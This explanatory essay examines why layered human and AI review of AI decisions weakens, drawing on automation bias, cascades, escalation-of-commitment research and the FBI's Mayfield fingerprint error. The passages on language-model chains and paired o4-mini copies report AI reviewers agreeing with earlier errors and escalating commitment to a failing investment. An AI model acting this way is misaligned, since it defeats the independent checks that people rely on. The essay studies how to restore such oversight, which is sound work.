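# How review weakens when AI decisions pass through several approvals, and what restores it

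## How an AI decision passes through several reviewers, and why later checks can weaken

In an approval pipeline, one reviewer after another accepts, rejects or passes on an AI system's output. The reviewers may be people, other AI systems or both. The idea is older than AI. For example, two radiologists read the same mammogram, and two nurses calculate the same drug dose. Each extra reviewer is another chance to notice a mistake.

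Suppose a customer makes a household insurance claim for water damage and uploads photographs and a plumber's bill. An AI system reads them and proposes a payment of £2,400. A claims handler accepts the proposal, a colleague (the checker) confirms it, a manager signs, and the insurer pays. If the bill was for a different address, all three people had a chance to catch the error, but they had different ways to review the claim. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between people who can only stop the machine, people who make a single choice at the end, and people who go back and forth with it. The handler can ring the customer or ask the system to read the bill again, while the manager can probably only sign or refuse.

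The EDPS, the European Union's data protection supervisor, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person to the process does not by itself improve outcomes. The same is true of adding a handler, a checker and a manager. How much the checker and the manager add depends on whether their reviews are independent of the handler's.

### What independence is worth

Suppose each of the three reviewers catches 80% of the errors that reach them, whatever the others concluded. Each reviewer's miss rate, the share of wrong items they let through, is then 20%. The handler passes 20% of the wrong proposals, the checker passes 20% of those, and the manager passes 20% of what remains, so the insurer pays 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the wrong proposals, or eight in every 1,000.

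That multiplication holds only if the reviews are independent, meaning that each reviewer's chance of missing an error does not depend on what earlier reviewers concluded. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, Cymek (2024) makes the same calculation for inspectors who each find 70% of faulty parts. Two inspectors together would find 91%, and three would find 97.3%. Cymek adds that people who check the same thing are rarely independent in practice.

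If the checker and the manager each catch only 20% of the errors that reach them, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% get through. The insurer then pays 128 of the 1,000, sixteen times as many as when all three reviewers catch 80%. The handler alone would have let through 200, so two more salaries have reduced the number only from 200 to 128. Each of those 128 files carries three signatures, just as it would if the checks were working.

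For decades, engineers who estimate how often plant operators err have used the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which has five levels of dependence between one human action and the next, from zero to complete. Low dependence moves the later person's miss rate 5% of the way from its independent value to 100%, so 20% becomes 24%. Complete dependence makes it 100%. The 80% in the insurance example is three quarters of the way from 20% to 100%. Yang and Park, in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the numbers behind the levels never had a firm basis, so the levels are more useful for describing dependence than for measuring it.

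Reviewers can also fail together without knowing what the others decided. If four in five errors are obvious to every reviewer and the fifth is invisible to all of them, each reviewer catches 80%, and three together still catch only 80%. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for panels that average their scores. If the biases of k reviewers have a correlation of ρ, the panel removes bias about as well as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent reviewers. Twelve reviewers with a correlation of 0.9, which similar training might produce, are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. Averaging still reduces their random noise, so the panel is more confident than a single member but almost as biased.

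AI reviewers are prone to sharing blind spots. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Only reviewers who differ from one another can help with this. Hiding earlier verdicts does not, because shared blind spots are a separate problem from the way an early acceptance weakens later checks.

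### How an early acceptance weakens the checks after it

That damage has three causes: commitment, influence and reduced effort.

Commitment is the defence of a decision one has made or inherited. If somebody queries the plumber's bill a week later, the handler who passed it has a reason to find the query unconvincing, because agreeing with it means owning up to a mistake. A new manager who never saw the claim can end up in the same position, having taken over the team's record along with the team. Where people go further and put more into a failing course of action because they have already chosen or invested in it, psychologists speak of escalation of commitment. (Escalating a case is something else entirely: sending a decision to a further reviewer, usually a human or a more senior one.)

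The handler's judgment can influence the checker even though she has no stake in it. She can see it and may reasonably treat it as evidence. She may also be open to anchoring, where a value or verdict seen beforehand pulls a person's judgment towards it, even if they don't believe it is any good. If she reads "£2,400" before she opens the file, she will probably settle closer to £2,400 than if she had added up the bill herself.

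Accepting a machine's earlier verdict without giving due weight to evidence against it is usually called automation bias. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped significantly, even among those with experience. A person may show this bias because they give contrary evidence too little weight or because they never look for it.

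The third cause is reduced effort, meaning reviewers not looking, and it can arise in several ways. One is habituation, in which people pay less attention to a request that has been repeated many times without consequence, as with browser warnings. Dhanorkar et al. (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, conclude from research on such warnings that a permission prompt does not ensure that anyone has understood the request. This matters for coding agents, which now ask for permission repeatedly. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a study of AI code review, describes two related effects alongside habituation. In vigilance decrement, people detect less after monitoring something for a long time, and in the cry-wolf effect, repeated false alarms make them slower to respond to a real one.

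Review also weakens when errors are rare, because people who seldom find a target tend to miss a larger share of the targets that are there. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Mammogram screening is one setting where targets are rare, with three to five cancers per thousand cases. The effect matters in any review pipeline that works well, because good early reviewers leave few errors for later reviewers to find.

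Later checks can also weaken because reviewers believe somebody else is checking. This is a form of social loafing, which means putting less effort into a task in a team than one would alone. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search images of circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a robot had apparently inspected and marked the boards. The robot's marks were perfect for three blocks of images, but in the fourth it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone. Both groups still uncovered nearly the whole surface of the boards and took their time. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students working after the robot kept searching but paid less attention. If so, an employer measuring time per item would not have noticed the problem.

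An earlier experiment by Cymek, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), found a larger loss. People who shared the monitoring of an automated system and did not expect feedback on their own performance found 25% fewer of its failures than people working alone. Even the teams' combined performance was no better than one person's. The loss disappeared when participants expected individual feedback, which suggests that the cause was motivation rather than the sharing of the task between two people.

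Seeing a colleague's work does not always make reviewers miss more, though. In the 2024 experiments, which simulated mammogram reading, Cymek found that inspectors who could see their partner's marks searched for less time than the partner had, but not measurably less than people working alone. Pairs with visible marks found about 67% of the targets in the last block, compared with 70% for pairs with hidden marks. With around 20 people in each position, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference, but they are evidence against assuming that a visible verdict must ruin the next check.

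### Why some relaxation is rational

A checker who relaxes a little is not necessarily doing anything wrong. Suppose 5% of the AI's proposals are wrong, and the handler catches 80% of the errors and passes 95% of the good claims. Out of 10,000 claims, 500 are wrong and 9,500 are good. The handler passes 100 of the wrong ones and 9,025 of the good ones. The checker therefore receives 9,125 claims, of which 100 are wrong. In the form of Bayes' rule:

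P(wrong | approved) = (0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 1.1%

The handler saw one error in every 20 claims, but the checker sees only one in every 91. If she is as good as the handler and works independently, she catches 80 of the 100 errors that reach her and passes on about 8,600 claims containing the other 20, or one error in every 430 claims. A manager with the same skill who spent ten minutes on each of those claims would work roughly 90 hours for every error caught. That is far too long for a £2,400 payment, but it may be reasonable for a decision to arrest somebody.

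The checker's objections look even worse. She catches 80 errors but also objects to 451 good claims, so only 15% of her objections are right. If her only aim were to be right more often than wrong, she should approve every claim. Objecting makes sense only if paying a wrong claim costs at least six times as much as querying a good one. That is often true, but it has to be part of her instructions, and a reviewer whose employer counts needless objections against her will conclude that she should approve everything.

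The 1.1% also depends on the handler catching 80% of errors. If he knows that two more people will look, and eases off until he catches only 20%, he passes 400 of the 500 errors. Then 4.2% of the decisions that reach the checker are wrong, barely better than the AI's raw output, but the tick on the form looks the same as before. Even with good records, it is hard to tell deserved trust from habit. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written code approved more of it over time, but could not fully rule out deserved trust as a reason.

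### Information cascades

Economists have modeled what happens when everyone in a line reasons like the checker who suppresses her objections. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person does best to copy the people ahead, regardless of his or her own information.

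In their simplest model, people decide one after another whether to accept or reject something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has a private hint that is right with probability p, which is somewhat above one half. Everyone sees the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), calls the first two people Ann and Bob. Ann follows her hint. If Bob's hint agrees with Ann's decision, he makes the same decision. If it disagrees, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin.

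Suppose Ann and Bob both accept. Carol knows that Ann's hint was favourable and that Bob's probably was, and together these outweigh a single unfavourable hint of her own, so she accepts whatever her own hint is. Everyone after her can work out that her acceptance carried no information. They are therefore in the same position she was, and they accept too, even though nobody is lazy or biased.

If each hint is right 80% of the time, Carol ignores her own hint in 84% of cases. The chance that the line eventually settles on the right answer is p(p + 1) / 2(1 − p + p²), where p is the chance that a hint is right. This comes to 85.7%, compared with 80% for one person alone. A majority vote of three people who never saw one another's verdicts would be right 89.6% of the time, more often than even an endless line of reviewers who see the earlier verdicts.

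The paper behind this model illustrates it with a manuscript that goes from journal to journal, with each referee learning of the earlier rejections. One acceptance ends the process, so only a cascade of rejection can form. An approval pipeline works the other way. A rejection normally removes the claim, so the third reviewer, like Carol, always follows two acceptances. The model assumes that a wrong approval and a wrong rejection are equally bad for the reviewer. A manager for whom a wrong approval would be much worse has good reason to act on a doubt that Carol would drop.

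If people see the earlier hints as well as the decisions, evidence keeps accumulating and those later in line end up deciding correctly. A note that reads "bill address not checked" is more useful to the manager than a tick. Scores can help for the same reason, because a reviewer who has some doubt can lower a score a little even when the doubt wouldn't change a yes to a no.

The order of review also matters, because if the first person is even slightly better informed than the rest, everyone else copies them at once. According to the 2021 review, judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, and US Navy courts still use such an order. AI approval pipelines do the opposite whenever the AI's proposal comes first and the handler believes it is more accurate than his own reading. But cascades rest on so little evidence that one new fact, made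 known to everybody, can break them.

Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, looked for cascades in a chain of only language models. Four agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, reviewed synthetic credit applications one after another in all 24 possible orders. With the smallest model, approval rates ranged from 67% to above 95% depending on the order alone. The paper gives a wider range elsewhere, so it is more certain that order matters than how much. With the large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time, and later agents corrected almost none of the earlier errors.

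All four agents in the chain ran on the same model, so they would often have agreed without seeing each other's answers, and what looks like a cascade may partly reflect that. The models are also old now. Having the agents vote separately necessarily removed the effect of order, but with the smallest model, the judge that combined the votes approved about 98% of applications, including 95% of those with poor credit.

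### Which remedy goes with which cause

If a check is weak because the reviewer is committed to an earlier approval, the natural remedy is a new decision-maker who did not approve the claim and will not be blamed for it. If it is weak because earlier reviews influence the reviewer, the remedy is blind review, in which the reviewer does not see earlier verdicts or scores. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that each AI agent give its first answer without seeing any other agent's, and that no agent always go first.

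Organisations can use tests and audits to counter reduced effort by reviewers. They can plant test cases with known errors among the real ones and tell each reviewer how many they caught. Or they can use random escalation, sending a randomly chosen share of decisions to a further reviewer whether or not anything looks wrong.

The remedies address different problems, so one cannot replace another. A new manager who sees two approvals on a file has no earlier decision of their own to defend, but is fully exposed to the influence of those approvals. Hiding the handler's verdict from a checker removes that influence, but her attention can still fade by her four-hundredth claim of the day. Planted errors may keep the handler alert to the next bill, but they give him no reason to reconsider the last one. Blinding also deprives the checker of useful evidence, because she can't see the handler's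 verdict. She can avoid much of this loss by recording her own verdict before she sees his.

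## Staw's investment experiment, with people and with language models

Much of the research on how people defend their earlier decisions builds on Barry Staw's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976). Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play the financial vice-president of a company with falling profits. The company had two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products, and the student chose which one would get $10 million for research and development. Five years later in the story, the company had $20 million more to invest, and this time the student could split it between the divisions in any proportion.

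Staw varied how the first investment turned out and who had made it. Some students read that the chosen division had returned to profit while the other kept declining, and others read the reverse. In the high-responsibility condition, students made the first choice themselves, wrote a brief justification of it and put their names on each page of the materials. In the low-responsibility condition, students learned that another financial officer had made the first choice, and they decided only how to allocate the $20 million.

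Staw measured commitment by how much of the $20 million students gave to the division that had received the first $10 million. They gave the most when they had picked that division themselves and then seen it do badly. Staw explained this as self-justification. Cutting off a failing division means admitting that $10 million went to the wrong place, and people who want to think well of their own judgement can put off that admission by funding the division again. Someone who has taken over another officer's mistake has nothing to admit. In the insurance example, the handler who accepted the plumber's bill is in the high-responsibility condition, and a manager who takes over the file is in the low-responsibility one.

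Nobody can say exactly how much money a struggling division should get, since a recovery may follow five bad years. *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm* (Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt, 2012) explains that researchers therefore compare people who made the first decision with people who did not, and treat the extra money the responsible group gives as escalation of commitment. The comparison can't show whether either group gave the right amount.

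### Other explanations of the result

Self-justification has several rivals, and they differ on what should happen when a file passes to somebody new.

Some of the commitment could come from the sunk-cost effect, in which people are more inclined to continue something once they have put money, effort or time into it. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that theatre-goers who had paid more for a season ticket went to more plays over the next six months, which they attributed to a wish not to appear wasteful. Sunk cost alone can't explain why it mattered who had made the first investment, because the $10 million was gone either way. But it does suggest that a new reviewer may not be neutral, since a new reviewer can dislike waste too.

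Whyte (1986) instead used prospect theory, an account of how people choose between risks. It assumes that each further dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. If losing $20 million hurts less than twice as much as losing $10 million, people will prefer an even chance of losing $20 million or nothing to a certain loss of $10 million. A vice-president who sees the failing division as a loss will therefore gamble on its recovery, while a newcomer, who has lost nothing yet, has no such reason to gamble.

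Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, proposed a simpler explanation based on preference. People who choose the Consumer division mostly do so because they like its prospects, while some of the people who hear that someone else chose it would have chosen Industrial. The responsible group will therefore give Consumer more on average even if nobody is defending an earlier choice. In two experiments, people who had not made the first decision but agreed with it reinvested about as much as people who had made it. Once the researchers took preference into account, responsibility had no additional effect.

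Sticking with a choice may also often be sensible. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that many supposed sunk-cost errors are not mistakes, and that the convincing examples mostly come from organisations, where competition is a likelier cause than psychology. Persistence can also have social benefits. In four experiments and a replication with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that observers rated people who stuck with an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who pulled out. When there was no earlier investment, observers rated the people who pulled out higher. A handler who reverses an approval may be right about the claim and still look worse to colleagues, which gives him a reason to stand by the approval that has little to do with self-deception.

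Whatever the motive, it seems to affect how people weigh evidence more than which evidence they look for. In three experiments, Schultze and colleagues found that people responsible for a failing investment were no more likely than others to seek out information that favoured reinvesting. Two of the paper's four experiments tested how people evaluated information, and in both the responsible group was biased towards information that supported reinvesting. This bias accounted for part of the extra money they put in.

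A log of the documents each reviewer opened would therefore not show an insurer which reviewers are committed. The handler may reread every line of the plumber's bill, notice the wrong address and decide it is probably a typing error.

### How well the result has held up

Staw's experiment had no close replication for decades. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) then repeated it with 400 people recruited online in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. They also report the original statistics, which show that the famous result was modest. In 1976, responsibility accounted for about 6% of the variation in how much students gave, and outcome for about 7%. The interaction between the two, which is the effect that self-justification specifically predicts, accounted for about 2%.

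In the replication, people gave these average amounts, out of $20 million, to the division that had received the first investment:

| Who made the first decision | Division then did well | Division then did badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
| Another financial officer | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

As in 1976, people gave more to a division they had picked themselves. They did so whether it had done well or badly, but the gap was larger after success ($2.47 million) than after failure ($1.42 million). Self-justification predicts a larger gap after failure, because a person whose choice has succeeded has nothing to justify. The preference explanation, that people liked the division they had picked and continued to like it, fits these figures better. Participants also gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones, whereas the students in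 Staw's experiment had done the reverse.

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of the exercise to 365 people. Participants put more money into successful divisions, but who had made the first choice had no detectable effect on how much they invested. Skill with numbers and a habit of reflection made no difference either. The Polish version left out the written justification of the first choice. Writing a defence of a decision may help commit a person to it, but this experiment can't show whether the omission affected the result.

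Earlier results were also mixed. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only people who had picked a division that then failed, and found that they either cut its funding or split the money about evenly. Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993), in *Escalation bias*, made seven comparisons in decisions about advertising and product design and found little evidence of the effect. By contrast, *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad outcomes both contributed to the effect, although it could occur without them.

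The broadest evidence in favour is *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman, Conlon, McNamara and Miles that pooled the published research. Commitment rose with personal responsibility for the first decision, the money and time already spent, closeness to completion and the threat to a person's self-image. But failed experiments often go unpublished, so the two recent replications are better evidence about the size of the effect in Staw's own task.

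People probably favour their own earlier choices, by an amount that varies a lot between settings. The evidence that failure makes them cling harder to those choices is much weaker. The first finding matters more for an approval pipeline, because a handler who looks again at a claim he has approved will tend to approve it again, whether he is protecting his pride or still thinks the bill looks fine.

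### Whether a later reviewer inherits the commitment

Staw's low-responsibility condition is the best evidence that commitment stays with the person who made the decision. Students who took over another officer's failed investment put less into it than students who had made the investment themselves. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, people in this position gave the failing division an average of $6.99 million, the lowest of the four conditions. A manager who was as detached from the handler as these participants were from an imaginary financial officer would inherit little commitment.

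Managers are rarely that detached. They may have hired the handler, argued for the AI system or told their own boss that the backlog was under control. They may also have formed an opinion of the claim before anyone asked them to sign it.

Research on staff appraisals shows that having an opinion about a hire can bias later ratings, even when the rater didn't make the decision. Schultze and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had selected a job applicant later rated that person's poor performance more generously than people who had played no part in the selection. Schoorman (1988) found that workplace supervisors who had wanted to hire an employee gave that employee better ratings than supervisors who had had no say. Supervisors who had opposed the hire but were overruled gave worse ratings.

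Some of the supervisors may have been good judges of applicants, so the people they favoured did perform better. That can't explain the experiments, where everyone rated the same record. If the workplace finding is also a bias, it can make reviewers too harsh as well as too lenient. A checker who objected to a claim and was overruled will be unusually hard on the next similar claim. This may catch errors, but the checker is no more independent than one who is too lenient.

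A person may also stay committed to someone else's decision because of a personal connection to whoever made it. In *Vicarious Entrapment* (2009), Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky give the example of Lyndon Johnson, who inherited 16,000 troops in Vietnam from John Kennedy, a fellow Democrat, and had 537,000 there near the end of his presidency. A war has too many causes for this example to show whether the connection mattered, so they ran three experiments.

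In one experiment, 55 students read that a young man called BG had invested $5 million in a division that then did worse than its rival. The researchers told some students to imagine BG's thoughts and feelings as he decided, and told others to stay objective. Each student then took over as vice-president and split a further $10 million between the two divisions. Students who had imagined BG's thoughts and feelings gave his division $5.29 million on average, compared with $3.87 million from the others.

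Another experiment used a disappointing employee instead of an investment. Students who had been told to imagine a day in the hiring manager's life gave the employee larger pay rises and more holiday than students who had written about the manager without that instruction.

The third experiment used 33 economics students, who presumably knew about the sunk cost fallacy. Some wrote about a time they had worked with others, and the rest about a time they had worked alone. They knew nothing about the person who had made the first investment. Even so, the students who had written about teamwork gave the failing division $5.45 million out of $10 million, compared with $3.33 million from the other group. The teamwork group also felt worse about themselves when they learned how the investment had turned out, as though they were partly responsible for the failure.

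These experiments were small. Even if the real effects were as large as the ones Gunia and colleagues measured, three experiments of these sizes would all reach statistical significance less than a quarter of the time. The true effects are therefore probably smaller, and a large replication would be useful. The idea is still plausible, and it applies to most workplaces, where the checker sits near the handler, eats lunch with him and will need his help next week.

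Białek and colleagues suggest that inherited commitment may produce a result like theirs. If people treat someone else's investment as their own, both groups will be committed and an experiment will find no difference between them. They cite a study by Olivola (2018) in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake when someone else had put time and money into it. They reject this explanation for their data because participants gave more to successful divisions than to failing ones. That argues against strong commitment, but not against mild commitment that affects both groups equally.

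If people who merely agree with a decision stick to it as firmly as people who made it, as the preference explanation suggests, then bringing in a new reviewer with the same training and preferences changes little. Two claims handlers who both learned to approve plumbers' bills under £3,000 with little scrutiny will both approve this one and later defend it, even if they have never met.

### What loosens the commitment

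An organisation can make it easier for a reviewer to abandon an earlier approval, or it can give the decision to somebody else.

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several ways to reduce people's commitment to a losing course of action. One was to set a minimum target in advance and change course if the project missed it. An insurer could do this by sending any claim with a mismatched address back for a full review, no matter who has signed it. Another was to make a bad result less threatening, so that a claims handler, for example, doesn't expect a reprimand for every mistake discovered. They also tried judging people on how carefully they had decided instead of on how things turned out. All three methods reduced commitment.

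The last of them has since failed to replicate. Schulz-Hardt et al. (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the original effects. They then strengthened the accountability treatment, but the replication as a whole still failed. Judging reviewers by their process may be fairer, since a careful reviewer can approve a claim that later proves false, but it would be unwise to rely on it to make them change their minds.

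Advance limits look more promising for an approval pipeline, mainly for practical reasons. The insurer can write the rule before anyone has a stake in a particular claim, and software can apply it. The handler then doesn't have to decide that his earlier approval was wrong, because the software reopens the file. But somebody has to foresee the kind of error, and a rule about addresses won't catch a plumber who inflates the bill.

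Part of the evidence for changing the decision-maker comes from banks. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) found that banks whose senior managers had changed later recognised and wrote off more of their bad loans. A new manager had not approved the loans and could admit that the money was gone. This evidence is more persuasive than experiments in which students divide an imaginary budget, because the bank managers were making decisions about real money.

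But new managers have another motive for writing off old loans. Losses they declare in their first months look like their predecessor's fault, and later results look better by comparison. Some banks may also have replaced their managers because the loans were bad. A claims manager has no similar incentive to find errors in a colleague's files, so the bank figures may overstate how much changing the reviewer would help with claims.

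Direct tests of the remedy have given less clear results. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An empirical test of Staw and Ross's prescriptions*, found only conditional support for making different people responsible for the first decision and later ones. Two experiments by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022), in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?*, gave mixed results. Software teams that rotate reviewers of AI-written code rely on the same remedy, so its benefit there is also uncertain.

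Gunia and colleagues recommend bringing in true outsiders. For the insurer, that might mean a reviewer from another office, whom the handler's manager does not appraise. This reviewer would be less likely to share the handler's embarrassment, and perhaps his habits, but would know less about local plumbers.

### The same task with a language model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials across four studies.

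The study closest to the original had 2,000 trials, with 500 in each condition. After a bad outcome, o4-mini gave the failing division an average of $4.65 million out of $20 million when it had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had. After a good outcome, it gave $14.41 million and $14.19 million. The model responded to results far more strongly than people did, giving a division about $9 million or $10 million less after a failure than after a success. Dhanda and colleagues' participants gave $2 million or $3 million less. o4-mini also gave slightly less to its own failed choice than to a predecessor's, which is the reverse of escalation of commitment.

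That small difference may have nothing to do with responsibility. Only the high-responsibility prompt warned the model that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgement, which could make anyone more cautious about a losing division. o4-mini's training data probably also included Staw's experiment, along with an explanation of the mistake to avoid. If so, its good performance on this exercise would be a poor guide to how it would handle a water-damage claim.

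Another study made o4-mini an adviser, which is closer to the position of a checker. A human vice-president in the story had made the first investment and now proposed either to put more into the same division or to switch to the other. Barkett and colleagues report how often the model supported escalation of commitment, but the paper leaves it unclear what counted as support:

| The division's results | The vice-president's proposal | Rate of "support" |
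|---|---|---|
| Bad | Reinvest | 0% |
| Bad | Switch | 12.6% |
| Good | Reinvest | 5.6% |
| Good | Switch | 85.8% |

If "support" means agreeing with the vice-president, o4-mini nearly always objected to reinvesting in a successful division and usually approved of leaving one, the opposite of what it did as the investor. If "support" means favouring the division that received the first investment, the 85.8% makes sense but the 5.6% does not. On either reading, the 0% means that the adviser never backed putting more money into a failing division. That would be encouraging for AI checkers, but the rest of the table casts doubt on the coding.

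The most worrying results come from 500 conversations between two copies of the model. In each, the pair was responsible for an investment that had gone badly and exchanged three rounds of messages before the final decision. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation of commitment in 46.2% of conversations when one copy was the vice-president and the other only advised, and in 99.2% (249 of 251) when the two were peers who decided jointly.

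Taken at face value, this suggests that adding a second AI reviewer of equal rank can make decisions worse, but it does not show that commitment was the cause. Barkett and colleagues had no pairs that took over a stranger's failed investment, so they could not compare responsible pairs with newcomers as Staw had. Two peers who must agree might settle on whichever proposal comes up first, which would be influence rather than commitment. Telling the two apart would require running the same conversations with peers who had inherited the investment.

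The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The two rates add up to 364 cases of escalation of commitment among 500 conversations, so each condition should have had about 182 if rank made no difference. The paper gives this expected number as about 68, which is the right figure for the 136 conversations *without* escalation of commitment. The simplest explanation is a slip in one sentence. But if the labels are the wrong way round throughout, the true rates are 0.8% for peers and 53.8% for the hierarchy, and the finding reverses. The significance test gives the same result either way. The discussion is also confusing, because it groups this study with those in which the model behaved rationally and then calls its result perhaps the most concerning. Anyone designing a pipeline around the 99.2% rate should check the raw data first.

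The remaining study asked o4-mini to play a vice-president of finance with a lot at stake personally. He had championed one division for more than twenty years, and his stock options depended on it. His job was insecure, he was getting divorced and he had a child's college fees to pay. The division was declining while its rival gained momentum. Over 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95% of a $50 million budget.

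The model made no first decision here, and Barkett and colleagues did not try the same business figures without the personal details. A man whose stock options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it, even if he regrets having championed it. The model may just have played the character convincingly. The 2,000 trials also don't amount to 2,000 separate judgements, because the reported quartiles imply that at least a quarter of the answers were exactly 64.61% and at least another quarter were exactly 83.60%. Still, the result is a reason not to give an AI reviewer an elaborate career and a reputation to protect, which some prompts do in the hope of better work.

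All four studies used the same model, o4-mini, which newer models have long surpassed, and Barkett and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to later generations. Their clearest finding is that o4-mini did not defend its earlier choice when it worked alone and had no invented life story.

If a newer model did, the remedy would be easier than replacing a bank manager. A language model knows about its earlier approval only if the approval is in the text it receives or in a memory that the operator has connected to it. The insurer can therefore start a new session and supply the claim and the plumber's bill without the approval. But when an agent works for hours in a single session, the text it receives includes a record of all its previous decisions. A new session removes any earlier decision the model might have defended, but the same model will probably overlook the same things.

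## The Mayfield fingerprint error and checkers who knew the first verdict

Even a reviewer with no earlier decision to defend usually knows what the previous reviewer decided. This was true of the examiners who confirmed a fingerprint match for the FBI in March 2004. The match was wrong, and an innocent man spent two weeks in custody because of it.

### From twenty candidates to a "100% identification"

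On 11 March 2004, terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid and killed about 200 people. Spanish police found a plastic bag of detonators in a van near one of the stations and sent images of the fingerprints on the bag to other countries. *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of a 2006 report by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI Laboratory handled one of these prints, number 17.

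Terry Green, a supervisor there, marked seven features on the print so that a computer could compare it with the prints of more than 47 million people. The search of the criminal file produced a list of 20 candidates, ranked by similarity. Green compared them with print 17 by eye, decided that the fourth was a match and, as was normal practice, didn't go on to the others. The list gave no names, so Green used the candidate's file number to identify Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer whose prints were on file because he had been arrested as a teenager.

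FBI rules required a second examiner to verify every match. Michael Wieners, the unit chief, had already glanced at the two prints on Green's screen and said the comparison looked good. He assigned the verification to John Massey, a retired FBI examiner with 35 years' experience who worked for the laboratory on contract. Massey knew that a colleague had already declared a match. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and on 19 March he confirmed the match. Wieners then went over their results and agreed without doing a full examination himself. Another unit chief checked only that the written report was in the right format and contained the required information.

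Two more examiners looked at the prints informally, but neither had time to finish. Both noticed differences as well as similarities. Green had shown the prints to one of them partly because he was proud of the match, and that examiner thought he might have mentioned his concerns to Green in passing. Nobody had to write such doubts down, and the official report of the match didn't list the similarities it was based on.

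When the FBI applied to arrest Mayfield in May, its sworn statement described a "100% identification" by Green, verified by Massey and Wieners. A judge reading this would have counted three examinations. Wieners had studied the prints closely by then, but he had done so to prepare for a meeting where he would defend the match.

### The doubts from Madrid

That meeting was held because the Spanish police had compared print 17 with Mayfield's prints and, on 13 April, reported a negative result. Green and Wieners looked again. Two days later the laboratory told the FBI's counter-terrorism staff that it was "absolutely confident" in the match. The Inspector General points out that the laboratory had not yet asked why the Spanish examiners disagreed.

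Their main reason was that the upper left part of print 17 did not fit Mayfield's finger. Wieners had noticed this too, and later said it had given him "heartburn from the get-go". Green had attributed that part to a separate touch, perhaps by somebody else, and Wieners had accepted this explanation.

On 21 April, Wieners met about ten Spanish officials in Madrid. He had gone to explain the FBI's position and did not expect them to present their own. They did, and he had an answer to each difference they raised. The FBI's attaché, who translated, wrote the next day that all the Spanish staff "seemed satisfied". The attaché later told investigators that they had only agreed to look again, and that one of them had openly disagreed with Wieners.

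The FBI's sworn statement followed the attaché's memo. An early draft described the negative report, but the attaché objected that Spanish sources had shared it in confidence. The final version said only that the preliminary Spanish findings were "not consistent" with the FBI's, and that the Spanish police were believed to have left the meeting satisfied. The judge therefore received the approvals in full but few details of the Spanish objection. When Mayfield's lawyers cited press reports of Spanish doubts, he replied that, as far as he knew, the Spanish had come to agree with the FBI.

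The FBI also began to treat inferences from the match as evidence supporting it. Agents watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing that linked him to the bombings and no record of foreign travel. The FBI's statement to the court suggested that he had travelled on false documents. The Inspector General asked what evidence the FBI had for this claim when it first drafted it, and witnesses could cite only the fingerprint.

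The FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone a court can detain to secure their testimony. The judge then allowed his lawyers to choose a fingerprint expert, and they picked Kenneth Moses from three the FBI Laboratory had recommended. On 19 May, Moses testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian whose prints they had on file. Daoud's finger also matched the upper left part of the print.

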